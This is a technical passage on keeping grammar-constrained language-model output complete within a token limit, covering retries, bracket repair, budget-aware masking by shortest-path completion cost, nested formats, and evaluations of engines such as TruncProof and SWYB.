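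Retrying at the same limit is the simplest option and suits rare, random failures. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.1, all three attempts fail one time in a thousand. The user who reported the gpt-5.4-mini fault left out the file search results, allowed up to three retries and saw the remaining failures drop below 0.1%. With greedy decoding, a retry mostly repeats the same failure unless the developer changes the prompt or the settings. Anthropic warns that after a refusal during streaming, the model will keep refusing unless the developer resets the conversation.

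Retries also favour short answers. Suppose a request calls for a list of ten items, but the token limit leaves room for only eight. Nine runs in ten would list all ten items but hit the limit, while one in ten stops after six. A program that retries until the text parses will accept only the six-item lists, which are complete according to the grammar but lack four of the requested items.

Resuming avoids this bias. The server keeps the tokens, the automaton's state or stack, and the model's stored calculations for the text so far, then raises the limit and continues from the same point. The mask and the model's probabilities are the same as if the limit had been higher from the start, and the server doesn't have to generate the first part again. However, a run that was looping will continue to loop.

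An outside developer usually can't resume a run in this way. Anthropic's published continuation code for ordinary text sends the partial answer back with a message asking the model to continue. If this second request includes the schema, the engine restarts from its starting state and requires a new object. Joining the partial text `{"n":4` to the new answer `{"n":42}` gives `{"n":4{"n":42}`, which doesn't parse. Without the schema, the model might return just `2}`, but nothing forces it to. Anthropic used to let developers supply the first words of the answer themselves (prefilling) with some models, but this doesn't work with JSON outputs.

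Backtracking one token at a time, as Nagy and colleagues do at dead ends, frees only one token per step after a cutoff. It is more useful to return to a boundary in the grammar, such as the start of the current array item or the last point before a run of blank lines. To do this, the engine has to record where each item began and its own state at that point. Backtracking can fix output that looped near the end. If the whole answer was too long, backtracking can only produce a shorter one, and the engine has to select which content to drop.

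### Closing the brackets afterwards

The cheapest repair leaves the model out entirely. A small program adds whatever the text needs in order to parse:

1. It reads the text from the start, keeps a list of the open braces and brackets, and notes whether the text ends inside a string.
2. If it does, the program removes any half-written escape and adds the closing quotation mark.
3. It removes a comma at the end, or a key that has no value yet.
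4. It adds the missing closing brackets in reverse order.

This is useful for display. OpenAI's libraries can parse a response while the model is still writing it, so an application can show the fields one by one. A partial list does little harm on screen if the full one replaces it a moment later, but after a cutoff no full version follows.

Suppose a kitchen asks a model for the allergens in a dish, and the complete answer would list ten. The run reaches its limit after the seventh:

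`{"dish":"curry","allergens":["peanuts","soy","wheat","sesame","fish","milk","eggs"`

The program adds `]}`. The result parses and fits the schema, but it leaves out shellfish, mustard and celery. A parsing error would have stopped the process or led to another attempt. The repaired list looks complete, so someone could rely on it and serve the dish to a guest with a shellfish allergy.

Numbers have a similar problem. If the model is writing `{"n":1250}` and the limit falls after `12`, the repair gives `{"n":12}`. A number has no closing mark like a string's quotation mark, and it ends only when another character follows it, so a more careful program could discard a number at the very end of the text. The same test wouldn't work on the list of allergens, because all seven items are complete and nothing in the text shows that three more were coming.

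A developer can detect such cutoffs by adding a required field after the list, for example `"complete":true`. OpenAI's service writes keys in schema order. Anthropic's writes required keys before optional ones, so the list must also be required there. If the run stops inside the list, the repaired object lacks the last field and fails a check against the schema, unless the repair program fills in missing fields. If the run stops inside the last field, the list is already whole.

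## Guaranteeing a complete output within a token limit for flat formats

A repair program can close the brackets of a truncated object, but it can't recover content that the model had no room to write. An engine can prevent truncation by tracking how many tokens remain and forbidding any token after which the output could no longer finish within the limit. For flat formats, which a finite automaton can describe, the engine needs one extra number per state to do this. Unlike caps on individual fields, this method also works when strings and numbers have no maximum length.

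### Completion cost as a shortest path

The completion cost of a state is the smallest number of tokens that lead from it to an accepting state. To compute it, the engine treats the automaton as a graph with an arrow from one state to another wherever at least one token leads there. Each arrow costs one token, however many characters the token contains. If $\delta(s,v)$ is the state that token $v$ leads to from state $s$, then the cost $C(s)$ is 0 for an accepting state, and otherwise

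$$C(s) = 1 + \min_{v} C(\delta(s,v)).$$

The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves these equations in rounds. It starts with 0 for the accepting states and infinity for all others. In each round it recalculates every state's cost from the costs of its successors, and it stops when a round changes nothing. For the earlier `{"n":42}` automaton and its toy vocabulary, the rounds are:

| Round | States that receive a cost | Cost | Next token on a shortest path |
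|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 (object closed) | 0 | none |
| 1 | 5 (before the first digit) and 6 (after a digit) | 1 | `2}` from both, or `}` from state 6 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 2 | `":` and `:` |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | `n` |
| 4 | 0 and 1 | 4 | `{"` and `"` |

The shortest output is therefore `{"n":2}`, which takes four tokens. A shortest path never visits a state twice, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of states. When every arrow costs one token, a breadth-first search backwards from the accepting states gives the same numbers and processes each arrow only once.

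The minimum number of tokens needed to finish from a state depends on the vocabulary as well as the format. If a user bans the token `2}`, the minimum for state 5 rises to 2 and the shortest output takes five tokens. If the user also bans `}`, the minimum stays infinite for every state except 7, so all the other states are dead ends.

The graph stays small even with a large vocabulary. With 104 states and 248,320 tokens, a complete table of next states has about 26 million entries, but the search needs at most one arrow for each of the 10,816 pairs of states.

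### The budget-aware mask

Let $r$ be the remaining budget before the next token. The engine allows an ordinary token $v$ only if the format permits it and

$$1 + C(\delta(s,v)) \le r.$$

The 1 accounts for the token itself. The end token needs no such check because the mask allows it only when the output is already complete. The engine already works out each token's next state for the ordinary mask, so the rule adds only one lookup and one comparison per token.

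Suppose the object has an optional second field, a string `t` that may be empty, and the model has written `{"n":7`. It can add another digit, close the object with `}`, or start the second field with `,"t":"`. Assume each of these is one token and no token combines a digit with a brace.

| Next token | Tokens still needed afterwards | Smallest remaining budget that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| `}` | 0 | 1 |
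| another digit | 1 | 2 |
| `,"t":"`, if `"` and `}` are separate tokens | 2 | 3 |
| `,"t":"`, if `"}` is one token | 1 | 2 |

With two tokens left, the engine forbids opening the string if the closing quotation mark and brace are separate tokens, but allows it if `"}` is a single token. With one token left, it allows only `}`.

The rule also prevents the truncation in the earlier run, where a limit of five tokens cut the output off at `{"n":42`. After the `4`, one token remains, so the engine forbids `2` and allows only `}` and `2}`. Both close the object, and `2}` also gives the intended answer, 42.

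### Why every output is complete

Asadulaev proves that this rule works for any model and any way of choosing among the allowed tokens, provided that the automaton is trim and that the starting state's completion cost is no higher than the token limit. The proof shows that the current state's completion cost never exceeds the remaining budget, so $C(s) \le r$ at every step:

1. At the start, this is the condition on the token limit.
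2. If the current state is not accepting, some token begins a shortest completion. That token satisfies the rule, so the mask is not empty. If the state is accepting, the mask contains the end token.
3. Any ordinary token the decoder chooses reduces the budget to $r-1$. The rule ensures that the next state's cost is at most $r-1$, so the inequality still holds.
4. If the run stops with the end token, the output is complete. If it stops because the budget is zero, then $C(s) \le 0$, and only accepting states have a cost of zero. The output is complete in this case too.

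As with any mask, the decoder has to apply it before top-k or nucleus sampling.

The theorem also shows that no mask with the same guarantee can allow more tokens. The rule forbids a token that the format permits only when even the shortest completion after it needs more tokens than remain. An engine that allowed such a token would truncate the output whenever the model generated it.

In this basic form, the rule works even if the automaton is not trim. No number of tokens can complete the output from a dead end, so the rule already forbids every token that leads to one. Trimming becomes important once the engine writes text without calling the model.

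### Counting text that the format forces

In many places, a JSON schema allows only one continuation. After the name `"Maria"`, for example, a schema may allow only `,"age":`. Asadulaev's engine inserts such text directly instead of generating each token with the model. Here it adds two tokens, which also count towards the limit.

Choosing a token therefore requires room for that token, the forced tokens that follow it, and the fewest tokens that can complete the output after those. Suppose the age needs at least one digit and the closing brace is a separate token. Closing the name then requires 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 tokens, so the model can add one more token to the name when six tokens are left but has to close it immediately when five are left.

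If the engine left forced tokens out of its count, it would calculate that it needs three tokens to close the name and finish the object. With five left, it would allow another token in the name. The closing quotation mark, the two forced tokens and a digit would then use the remaining four, leaving no token for the object's closing brace.

The engine needs the automaton to be trim so that forced text always reaches either a choice or an accepting state. Otherwise, a loop with no exit and only one possible character at each step would produce forced text that never ends, and the engine could not count it.

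Arrows in the graph can now represent more than one token, so a plain breadth-first search no longer finds the path with the fewest tokens, but Bellman–Ford still does. Asadulaev runs each round of Bellman–Ford as one lookup across the table of next states, then takes the minimum for every state.

The engine splits forced text as the model's tokenizer would. The theorem assumes this split, so its result that no mask can allow more holds only for engines that use the same one. A different split might need fewer tokens and fit within a slightly lower limit.

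### When the rule takes effect

As long as the remaining token budget is enough to finish the output from any state in the automaton, the rule forbids nothing beyond the ordinary mask. The budget needed for this was between 17 and 38 tokens on Asadulaev's six schemas. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model would therefore write roughly the first 3,960 under the ordinary mask.

With greedy decoding, the rule never changes an output that would have fitted within the limit anyway. At every step, the rest of that output is a completion that fits, so the rule allows its next token. With sampling, the rule can change an output that would have fitted. Near the limit, it removes tokens that would make the output too long and redistributes their probability to the remaining tokens, so the same random draw can select a different token.

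Because the rule takes effect only near the limit, it also does little to stop loops. A model that fills a number with zeros can continue until the last few dozen tokens, when the engine makes it close the number and finish the object. The result parses, but the user pays for nearly all the tokens the limit allows and receives a useless value. Caps on whitespace and digits are therefore still worthwhile.

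The guarantee depends on how many tokens are left when the answer begins, so it can fail if the model reasons first. If a model spends 7,990 of 8,000 tokens on reasoning and the shortest valid object takes 25, no mask on the answer can make it fit in the remaining 10. The engine would have to end the reasoning while at least 25 tokens remained.

### Ninety tight limits

Asadulaev tested the rule with Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, using 4-bit weights and greedy decoding on a laptop. For each of six JSON schemas, he measured the length of the model's full answer, then repeated the request with token limits of 2, 4, 6 and so on, up to that length. In the table, a limit is feasible if at least one valid output fits within it.

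| Schema | Full answer (tokens) | Shortest valid output (tokens) | Feasible limits tested | Valid with the rule | Valid without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 34 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Tool call | 29 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Product | 57 | 37 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Event | 75 | 18 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Review classification | 58 | 22 | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| Contact card | 74 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| All | | | 90 | 90 | 3 |

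Few outputs were valid without the rule because almost all the limits tested were shorter than the full answer, and every truncated output was invalid. The three successes came from the schemas whose full answer had an even number of tokens, so the highest limit tested was exactly long enough. The comparison therefore does not measure how often truncation occurs under ordinary limits.

The theorem predicts the 90 successes, so they mainly show that the implementation follows it. A separate software test, in which an adversary rather than a model chose among the allowed tokens, comes closer to testing the claim that the theorem holds for any model. The work is a preprint by a single author, and the measurements cover one family of models on one machine. Readers can check the short proof themselves, but other groups would have to repeat the measurements to confirm that the engine behaves the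 same way elsewhere.

### What the shortened outputs contain

The event schema has fields for a title, a date, a location and a list of attendees. The content of its four published outputs changes as the token limit falls, but all four have the correct title, "The Applied AI Summit".

| Token limit | Date | Venue, city and country | Attendees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 (75 used) | 2026-11-12 | all three correct | three, with full names |
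| 48 | 2026-11-12 | all three correct | one, named "Dr." |
| 32 | 2026-11- | three empty strings | none |
| 24 | empty string | three empty strings | none |

When tokens run short, the early fields keep their full content for as long as possible, and the later ones are shortened or left empty. The engine reserves only the minimum tokens needed to complete the object, which can mean an empty string or an empty list for a remaining field. It doesn't plan how to divide the rest of the budget among the fields.

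A caller can't tell from the text alone that content is missing, because an event with one attendee and a shortened list of allergens are both valid. The `"complete":true` field suggested earlier for detecting truncation no longer helps, because the engine ensures that the output reaches that field even after shortening the list. The finish reason is not reliable either, since a shortened output may end with an ordinary end token. An engine could instead report to the caller whether the rule ever removed the model's preferred token.

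A developer can also set minimum lengths in the schema. If the venue needs at least one character and the list at least one attendee, the engine has to reserve tokens for them. The shortest complete output then needs more tokens, so some low limits that would have produced an empty venue and attendee list no longer allow any output. These minimums can't ensure that the second and third attendees are included, because the schema doesn't specify how many people the source text mentions.

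### Rejecting an impossible limit

If the shortest complete output is longer than the token limit, the engine can report this before it runs the model and include the smallest limit that would work. For the tool call in the test, that limit is 25 tokens. Without this check, a request with a limit of 24 would use all 24 tokens and return a fragment.

Asadulaev also tried 72 limits below the minimum for their schemas. None produced a valid output, with or without the rule. If the minimum is infinite, as with the banned closing tokens, no limit is high enough. The error message should distinguish a limit that is too low from an infinite minimum, since raising the limit solves only the first.

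A token limit that allows a complete output may still be far too low for a useful answer. The event schema needs at least 18 tokens, but the model's full answer took 75. The engine can calculate the minimum from the schema, but the length of a full answer depends on the text and the model.

### Related methods

*ABS* (2025) applies the same distance test to beam search. At each step, the algorithm discards every extension whose distance to an accepting state exceeds the number of remaining steps. If too few extensions survive, it fills the empty places in the beam with copies of valid extensions. The paper proves by the same kind of induction that every candidate is in an accepting state at the final step.

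The distance test would guarantee a valid output even with a single candidate. The algorithm uses multiple beams to improve the text, ranking candidates by the automaton's structure as well as the model's probabilities. With a version of GPT-2 and a maximum length of 32 tokens, increasing the number of beams from 4 to 64 made generation about six times slower, though it was still faster than Ctrl-G, a method that estimates how likely each continuation is to satisfy the constraint.

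The text experiments in *ABS* require sentences to contain given words and don't test JSON. When the words also had to appear in a given order, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using the paper's algorithm succeeded every time. OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 99.8% of cases and GPT-4o in 73.9%, but these models were only prompted to meet the constraints.

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, store the same information in a different form. For each position, working backwards from the last, they mark which states can reach acceptance in exactly the number of steps that remain. They pad shorter outputs to full length so that this requirement does not exclude them. For a limit of 4,000 tokens and 104 states, this takes 416,000 yes-or-no entries instead of one number per state, but the method also handles nondeterministic automata,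 in which the same text can lead to several states at once.

As far as Dang and colleagues know, OpenAI's API, like Outlines and XGrammar, does not guarantee a complete output within a token limit. An engine with a different architecture can still add a simpler safeguard, such as the fixed reserve described in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026). With a limit of 100 tokens and a reserve of 20, the model writes at most 80 tokens under the ordinary mask, and the engine then appends an already verified completion of up to 20 tokens. If a single closing brace would have been enough, the model loses 19 tokens that it could have used for content. If the shortest completion takes more than 20 tokens, the reserve is too small.

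A fixed reserve also prevents the model from choosing the ending. Accepting-path decoding, a second method in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, avoids this by keeping one verified completion ready throughout the run. The decoder departs from that completion only if the model ranks another token higher and the engine has verified a completion for that token too. This suits formats in which a search can find some completions but can't calculate the exact number of tokens needed to finish. If a search fails, the decoder doesn't get stuck, because it can follow the stored completion. However, an incomplete search can reject a safe token, and the output then follows the stored completion instead of the model's preferred text.

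## Extending the guarantee to nested formats

For a flat format, an engine needs only the length of the shortest completion from each state of its automaton. In a nested format, that length also depends on the nesting depth. For example, `[` needs one closing bracket and `[[` needs two. A pushdown automaton's stack can grow without limit, so the automaton has infinitely many configurations (combinations of a state and the stack's contents), and no table can hold a separate length for each.

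The engine can still calculate the minimum number of tokens needed to finish the output as needed, because an outer array's closing bracket doesn't depend on what the inner arrays contain. It only has to store the minimum for each kind of open part and add up the minimums for the parts that are open.

### Adding up the open parts

Suppose a model is writing JSON without whitespace and has reached `[[{"a":`. The value after the colon needs at least one byte, such as `1`. The object then needs `}` and each of the two arrays needs `]`, so the shortest completion, `1}]]`, is four bytes long.

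Asadulaev turns this sum into a rule for recursive schemas. Let $b(q)$ be the smallest number of bytes that finish the innermost open part from state $q$, and let the stack $\sigma$ hold the states in which the outer parts resume. The shortest completion then has

$$B(q,\sigma) = b(q) + \sum_{r \in \sigma} b(r)$$

bytes. The value of $b(q)$ is 0 where the part may end. Elsewhere it is the cheapest of the available moves. Reading a byte costs 1 plus the cost of the next state. Starting a nested part costs as much as finishing that part and then finishing the outer one. A rule that never finishes, like the node that always needs another node, gets an infinite cost. The engine keeps the sum over the stack as a running total, so it doesn't have to read the whole stack at each step.

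Finishing a nested structure can take fewer tokens than bytes. If the vocabulary contains `}]]` as a single token, the model can finish `[[{"a":` with two tokens, `1` and `}]]`. Because one token closes three parts, adding up the tokens needed for each part separately would give too high a total. The byte count is exact because a byte never belongs to two parts. It is also an upper limit on the number of tokens needed, since every token has at least one byte.

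With $r$ tokens left, Asadulaev's rule allows a token only if the value of $B$ after it is at most $r - 1$. His Proposition 2 states that every run under this rule ends with a complete output, provided that every single byte is a token and the initial value of $B$ is within the token limit. The proof follows the one for flat formats. The next byte of a shortest completion is a token and lowers $B$ by one, so the mask always allows it. Text that the format forces also lowers $B$ by at least one per token.

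What the rule loses is the other half of the result for flat formats, where no mask with the same guarantee could allow more. Suppose the model has written `[[`, and the vocabulary contains single characters and the longer tokens `]]`, `{"a":` and `}]]`:

| Next token | Bytes needed afterwards | Tokens needed afterwards | Budget at which the byte rule allows it | Budget at which a completion fits |
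|---|---|---|---|---|
| `]]` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `1` | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| `[` | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| `{"a":` | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

With four tokens left, the engine forbids the object, although the model could write it and have one token to spare.

Long field names widen the gap between the byte count and the token count. Suppose an object has twenty required string fields with names as long as `description`. Even an empty field, such as `,"description":""`, takes 17 bytes, so the byte count for the object is about 340. If each field takes four tokens, the shortest output is only about 80 tokens. With a limit of 200 tokens, the engine would have to reject a request that it could have completed.

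The engine could also compute an exact token count, but it would have to track how far a token that begins in one part extends into the parts around it. This would require a much larger table, with a separate count for each combination of a state and an unfinished token.

Asadulaev tested the byte rule on four recursive schemas with 61 token limits, starting at eight tokens and rising in steps of six. With the rule, 54 outputs were valid, compared with 2 without it. Once a limit worked for a schema, every higher limit did too. The lowest working limit for each schema was between 12 and 20 tokens, so the seven failures were all at the lowest limits. The rule counts bytes rather than tokens, so a valid output might have fitted within some of those limits.

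### A stack with 64 entries

The stack in Asadulaev's engine holds 64 entries, so the engine enforces the format only up to 64 levels of nesting. Proposition 2 describes the format without this cap. If the innermost part can close when the stack is full, the model can still close it and return to the outer levels. If the format requires another nested part there, no valid token remains, and the engine stops with an error.

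Limits below 64 tokens avoid this problem. Each open level adds at least one byte to the count, so the budget rule keeps the depth within the remaining budget and the stack can't fill. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a model that only opens brackets reaches the cap long before the budget rule stops it. The engine could include the cap in the guarantee by storing a separate cost for each state at each depth.

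In another of Asadulaev's tests, a 2-billion-parameter model was asked for an arithmetic expression as a tree and kept nesting in this way. His engine stopped at the depth cap and llguidance at the token limit, and neither returned a valid tree. The test of token limits used only tasks that the model could complete.

The engine also forbids the token `}}` in these formats, because its tables cover only the top two stack entries, which is too few to check that token. The model can still produce the same text by writing the two braces separately. Closing several levels therefore often takes one token per brace, which brings the byte count closer to the actual number of tokens needed.

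### TruncProof: counting tokens unit by unit

Kato and Tarashima's engine, TruncProof, counts tokens instead of bytes in each lexical unit, then adds up the counts. The keyword `null` counts as four bytes in Asadulaev's method but as only one token in TruncProof if the vocabulary has a token for it.

TruncProof uses an LL(1) parser to find out which units are still missing. The parser starts from the grammar's top rule and expands it, choosing each rule based only on the next unit. Its stack lists everything left to match. After `[[{"a":`, the stack contains a value, a closing brace and two closing brackets, as well as optional places for further fields and items. Many engines use bottom-up parsers, whose stacks describe what they have already read, so the missing units are harder to list.

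Before generation, TruncProof computes two tables:

1. For each lexical unit and each state of the automaton that recognises it, the first table gives the fewest tokens that finish the unit. It has similar entries for pairs of consecutive units, since one token can span both. An unreachable ending has infinite cost.
2. For each symbol of the grammar, the second table gives the fewest tokens that write it out in full, found by adding up the costs of its units. A JSON value costs one token, because it can be a single digit.

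Both tables come from Dijkstra's algorithm, a shortest-path method for steps of unequal cost. The calculation takes about five seconds.

During generation, the engine repeats the following check before every token:

1. It divides the text into finished units and a remainder that may still grow.
2. The parser lists every unit, or pair of units, that can come next.
3. For each entry in this list and each token in the vocabulary, the engine looks up how many more tokens the listed units would need after that token.
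4. It adds the cost of everything that would then remain on the parser's stack.
5. It allows the token if the tokens already written, the token itself and this sum stay within the limit for at least one entry in the list.

If the text so far is `{"n":4` and the grammar covers JSON in general, the token `}` finishes the object and needs a budget of one token. Another digit needs two, for the digit and the brace. A comma needs five, because the grammar then requires a key, a colon, a value and the brace. If the vocabulary has a token for `"":`, an empty key with its colon, four are enough. TruncProof's count can therefore also be higher than necessary, and Kato and Tarashima call it an approximation. For the same reason, it counts four tokens to finish `[[{"a":`.

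As with flat formats, the mask doesn't become empty if the estimated number of tokens needed to complete the output is within the limit at the start. But the check in step 4 takes longer as nesting deepens, since the parser's stack grows.

### Valid JSON with the wrong content

Kato and Tarashima tested the engine on 100 tasks in which a model turns a description into JSON. Earlier work on these tasks allowed 400 tokens, about six times the average length of the reference answers. Kato and Tarashima instead limited each task to 1.1 times the length of its reference answer. All the engines enforced a general JSON grammar, and the schema appeared only in the prompt.

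Every output from TruncProof parsed. Without it, 1% to 36% did, depending on the engine, the model and the decoding method. The main cause of the failures was whitespace that the models added for readability. Asking for compact JSON in the prompt helped a little in several settings, but never raised the share that parsed above 19%. The other engines might have done much better with the whitespace caps described earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they perform with a well-chosen grammar.

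The contents were much less reliable. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for Gemma2-2B and the second is for Llama2-7B-Chat. An exact match means the parsed object is identical to the reference.

| Decoding with TruncProof | Output parses | Fits the schema | Exact match | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% / 100% | 62% / 51% | 21% / 2% | 25.7 / 19.0 ms |
| Beam search, ten beams | 100% / 100% | 85% / 67% | 37% / 29% | 60.8 / 37.0 ms |
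| Tree search | 100% / 100% | 86% / 70% | 58% / 41% | 518.1 / 209.2 ms |

With greedy decoding on Gemma2-2B, Outlines got 22% of the answers exactly right, although only 36% of its outputs parsed. TruncProof got 21% right. On Llama 2, Outlines and SynCode each got 4%, and TruncProof got 2%. The guarantee replaced broken objects with valid ones but produced no more correct answers. A greedy decoder uses its tokens on indentation until it nears the limit, then has to leave out whatever doesn't fit. Since the grammar contained no required fields, an object that closed after its second field counted as complete.

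Tree search reduces this damage by looking ahead. Before choosing each token, it runs 20 trial continuations, finishes each one greedily under the mask, and scores the finished text by its probability under the model. It then picks the token that led to the best score. An early newline that later forces the model to drop a field makes the finished text less probable, so the search tends to avoid it.

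This works only if the model assigns bad endings a low probability. With SynCode, a truncated output was typically more likely than the reference answer, so a search for likely text can favour truncation. For Outlines on Gemma2-2B, beam search reduced the share of parseable outputs from 36% to 4%. Under TruncProof's mask, outputs that reach the limit have to end unnaturally, and the model gives them a lower probability than the reference.

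The mask adds only 3.9 ms per token on Gemma2-2B and 1.4 ms on Llama 2, compared with 0.3 to 1.7 ms for XGrammar and SynCode. Most of the extra time needed for better content is spent on the search. At the speeds in the table, a 100-token answer from Gemma2-2B takes about 2.6 seconds with greedy decoding and 52 seconds with tree search.

### SWYB: distances for any context-free grammar

Some context-free grammars have no LL(1) parser, because one unit of lookahead isn't enough to choose a rule. Collura and colleagues handle these grammars with an engine called SWYB, which computes distances for a pushdown automaton directly. To keep the table of distances finite, SWYB includes only configurations with at most $H$ stack entries.

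The preparation assigns each lexical unit the number of tokens in its shortest string. It then works backwards from the accepting configurations and gives every configuration in the table its distance, the smallest total of these token counts over any sequence of units that leads to acceptance. For a schema-specific JSON grammar, the preparation took 0.29 seconds on average. For a grammar of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, it took 0.42 seconds with up to 50 nested parentheses. For SQL, a database query language, it took 3 hours and 40 minutes with $H = 13$, which allows three nested queries. The engine can reuse the result for every prompt with the same grammar.

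Generation uses beam search. With $K$ tokens left, SWYB extends each unfinished text in the beam as follows:

1. It collects the model's most likely tokens and adds tokens that the automaton proposes, namely the first token of each unit that may come next.
2. It runs each candidate through the automaton and discards those that break the grammar.
3. It discards candidates whose distance afterwards is more than $K-1$.
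4. It scores the rest and keeps the best texts overall.

A complete text stays in the beam unchanged and competes with the others. SWYB returns the best complete text at the end. The guarantee depends on the automaton's proposals, since without them every likely token might fail the checks and leave the beam empty.

Collura and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that SWYB returns only texts that the automaton accepts, and at least one if the starting distance is within the token limit. They show that at every step the beam contains a text that is either complete or close enough to finish within the limit. If that text is unfinished, the first token of its known completion is among the proposals. Any other unfinished text that passes the distance check can also be finished in time, so keeping only the best few always leaves a usable text.

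### Checking the theorem and the scores

The first part of the theorem holds because SWYB checks that a text is complete before returning it. But this guarantee concerns the automaton, so it doesn't protect against a mistake in translating the grammar. The paper's worked example contains such a mistake. The automaton accepts the example's answer, `()x`, but the printed grammar requires something between the parentheses.

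The proof of the second part requires the distance to fall with each token on the way to completion. As defined, however, the distance depends only on the state and the stack, which don't change until a lexical unit is finished. Suppose only one fixed word is missing, it takes three tokens, and three tokens remain before the limit. After the first token, the distance is still three but only two tokens remain, so the check discards a text that would have fitted. The proof works if the distance also accounts for the part of the word already written, and the software may do this. If it doesn't, SWYB could return nothing when the limit is very tight.

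Collura and colleagues also contradict themselves about what a large distance means. They first write that if the distance exceeds the remaining budget, no completion of that length exists within the table, but later they call the distance an upper bound and say that a large value doesn't rule out a shorter completion. The later statement is correct because SWYB adds up the units separately. It gives `[[{"a":` a distance of four, although `1` and `}]]` would finish it in two. A request may therefore still be possible when SWYB can't guarantee an output within the limit.

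A further problem concerns the scores. SWYB is supposed to favour tokens that bring the text closer to its end. It does this by moving a token's score part of the way towards the best score among the candidates. With the smallest allowed fraction set to 0.25, that fraction is

$$\alpha = 0.25 + 0.75 \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{D}{K-1}\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance that remains after the token. Take two tokens that both score 1 point below the best, with $K = 21$. A token that leaves a distance of 2 moves up by 0.325 points, and one that leaves a distance of 18 moves up by 0.925. The formula as printed therefore helps the token that is further from the end, and the numbers in the worked example follow it. This doesn't affect validity, which depends on the distance check alone.

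### Results at 120 tokens

Collura and colleagues tested SWYB with a limit of 120 tokens on 100 JSON tasks, 1,034 database questions in SQL and 6,185 drone-planning tasks in temporal logic. Every output followed its grammar. The table compares SWYB with the best other method for each model, in the order Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task and measure | Best other method | SWYB | SWYB's time per output |
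|---|---|---|---|
| JSON: output fits the schema | 90% / 90% / 89% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 4.0 / 3.5 / 4.1 s |
| SQL: query returns the right result | 59.2% / 49.4% / 61.5% | 61.1% / 51.5% / 62.8% | 9.9 / 6.3 / 13.0 s |
| Temporal logic: formula is equivalent to the reference | 24.4% / 15.2% / 31.0% | 29.6% / 22.1% / 31.6% | 1.7 / 0.8 / 1.5 s |

The gain in SQL is small because 93% to 99% of the queries were already valid without constraints. The unconstrained models took less than a second per query, and SWYB was 11 to 15 times slower, which is more than the "moderate" overhead that Collura and colleagues describe.

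Collura and colleagues tested SWYB without its extra components. With one beam instead of four and no score adjustment, all SQL queries were still valid, but only 22% to 26% returned the right result, compared with 46% to 61% for the unconstrained models. Using four beams raised SWYB's figures to between 51% and 62%, and adjusting the scores as well added at most 1.2 percentage points. They explain that with one beam, the model proposes only one token per step. If that token breaks the grammar, SWYB has to use one of the automaton's proposals, even if the model's second choice would have been legal and better. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from the short list of candidates rather than the token limit.

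### Do larger limits help?

Collura and colleagues conclude that raising the limit instead of tracking the budget barely helps, because an engine without a distance keeps opening new objects and arrays and has no information about when to close them. They repeated the JSON test for several other engines with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The table shows the results at the lowest and highest limits, with the models in the same order as before.

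| Engine | Parses at 120 | Parses at 4,096 | Fits schema at 120 | Fits schema at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 96 / 93 / 92% | 98 / 98 / 98% | 89 / 84 / 87% | 90 / 85 / 91% |
| Outlines | 94 / 93 / 95% | 99 / 95 / 100% | 90 / 90 / 89% | 91 / 92 / 93% |
| SynCode | 88 / 88 / 94% | 100 / 99 / 100% | 79 / 77 / 88% | 83 / 79 / 92% |

Raising the token limit increases the share of outputs that parse by up to 12 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase between 120 and 512 tokens. So a good part of the invalid outputs at 120 tokens were ordinary cutoffs, which a somewhat higher limit prevented.

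The schema figures improve less, but they don't measure termination. An object that parses but violates the schema is complete and has the wrong fields or types. SWYB used a separate grammar for each schema, but Collura and colleagues don't state whether the other engines received the schema as a constraint or only in the prompt. If an engine had enforced the full schema correctly, none of its finished outputs could have violated it. At 4,096 tokens, all of Outlines' outputs on Qwen2.5-7B parsed, but 7% violated the schema. Either Outlines was enforcing something weaker than the schema or it converted the schema incorrectly, and a distance to completion would fix neither problem.

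The running times are also evidence against endless nesting as the general explanation. SynCode's average time on Llama-3.1-8B rose roughly in proportion to the token limit, from 13 seconds at 512 tokens to 114 seconds at 4,096. At 120 tokens it had needed at least 25 ms per token, and 4,096 tokens at that speed take about 104 seconds, so most outputs apparently ran to the limit. Yet all of them parsed, and an output full of unclosed brackets would not have. The most likely explanation is that the model finished its object and then added whitespace. SWYB avoids this waste because it never extends a complete text. Unless the grammar requires an end mark, the same feature would be a drawback in a format where a complete output can be the start of a longer one, such as a query with an optional final condition.

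Outlines shows the opposite pattern on Llama-3.2-3B. Five of its 100 outputs failed to parse at every limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, while the average time stayed at about 1.9 seconds. The unconstrained model needs at least 8 ms per token, so if those five runs had continued to the limit each time, the average would have risen by at least 1.4 seconds between the lowest and highest limits. Something other than the token limit, such as a dead end or a faulty end token, must have ended these runs early.

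### Which engines track the remaining budget

Eight of the fifteen methods that Collura and colleagues compare use neither the remaining budget nor a signal such as distance to completion: Outlines, XGrammar, SynCode, Guidance, DOMINO, the TypeScript engine of Mündler and colleagues, and the grammar engines GreatGramma and Pre³.

Six methods do use such a signal. Three of them, GeLaTo, Ctrl-G and *ABS*, handle only formats that a finite automaton can describe. TruncProof handles LL(1) grammars, and SWYB and GenLM handle context-free grammars in general. The list rates a seventh method, SEM-CTRL, as partly budget-aware.

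Using such a signal does not guarantee a complete output. GenLM generates several candidate texts in parallel and gives more weight to the promising ones. In the JSON test at 120 tokens, 91% to 94% of its outputs parsed, about the same share as with Outlines or XGrammar, which don't use the budget.

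## Choosing a likely ending rather than the shortest one

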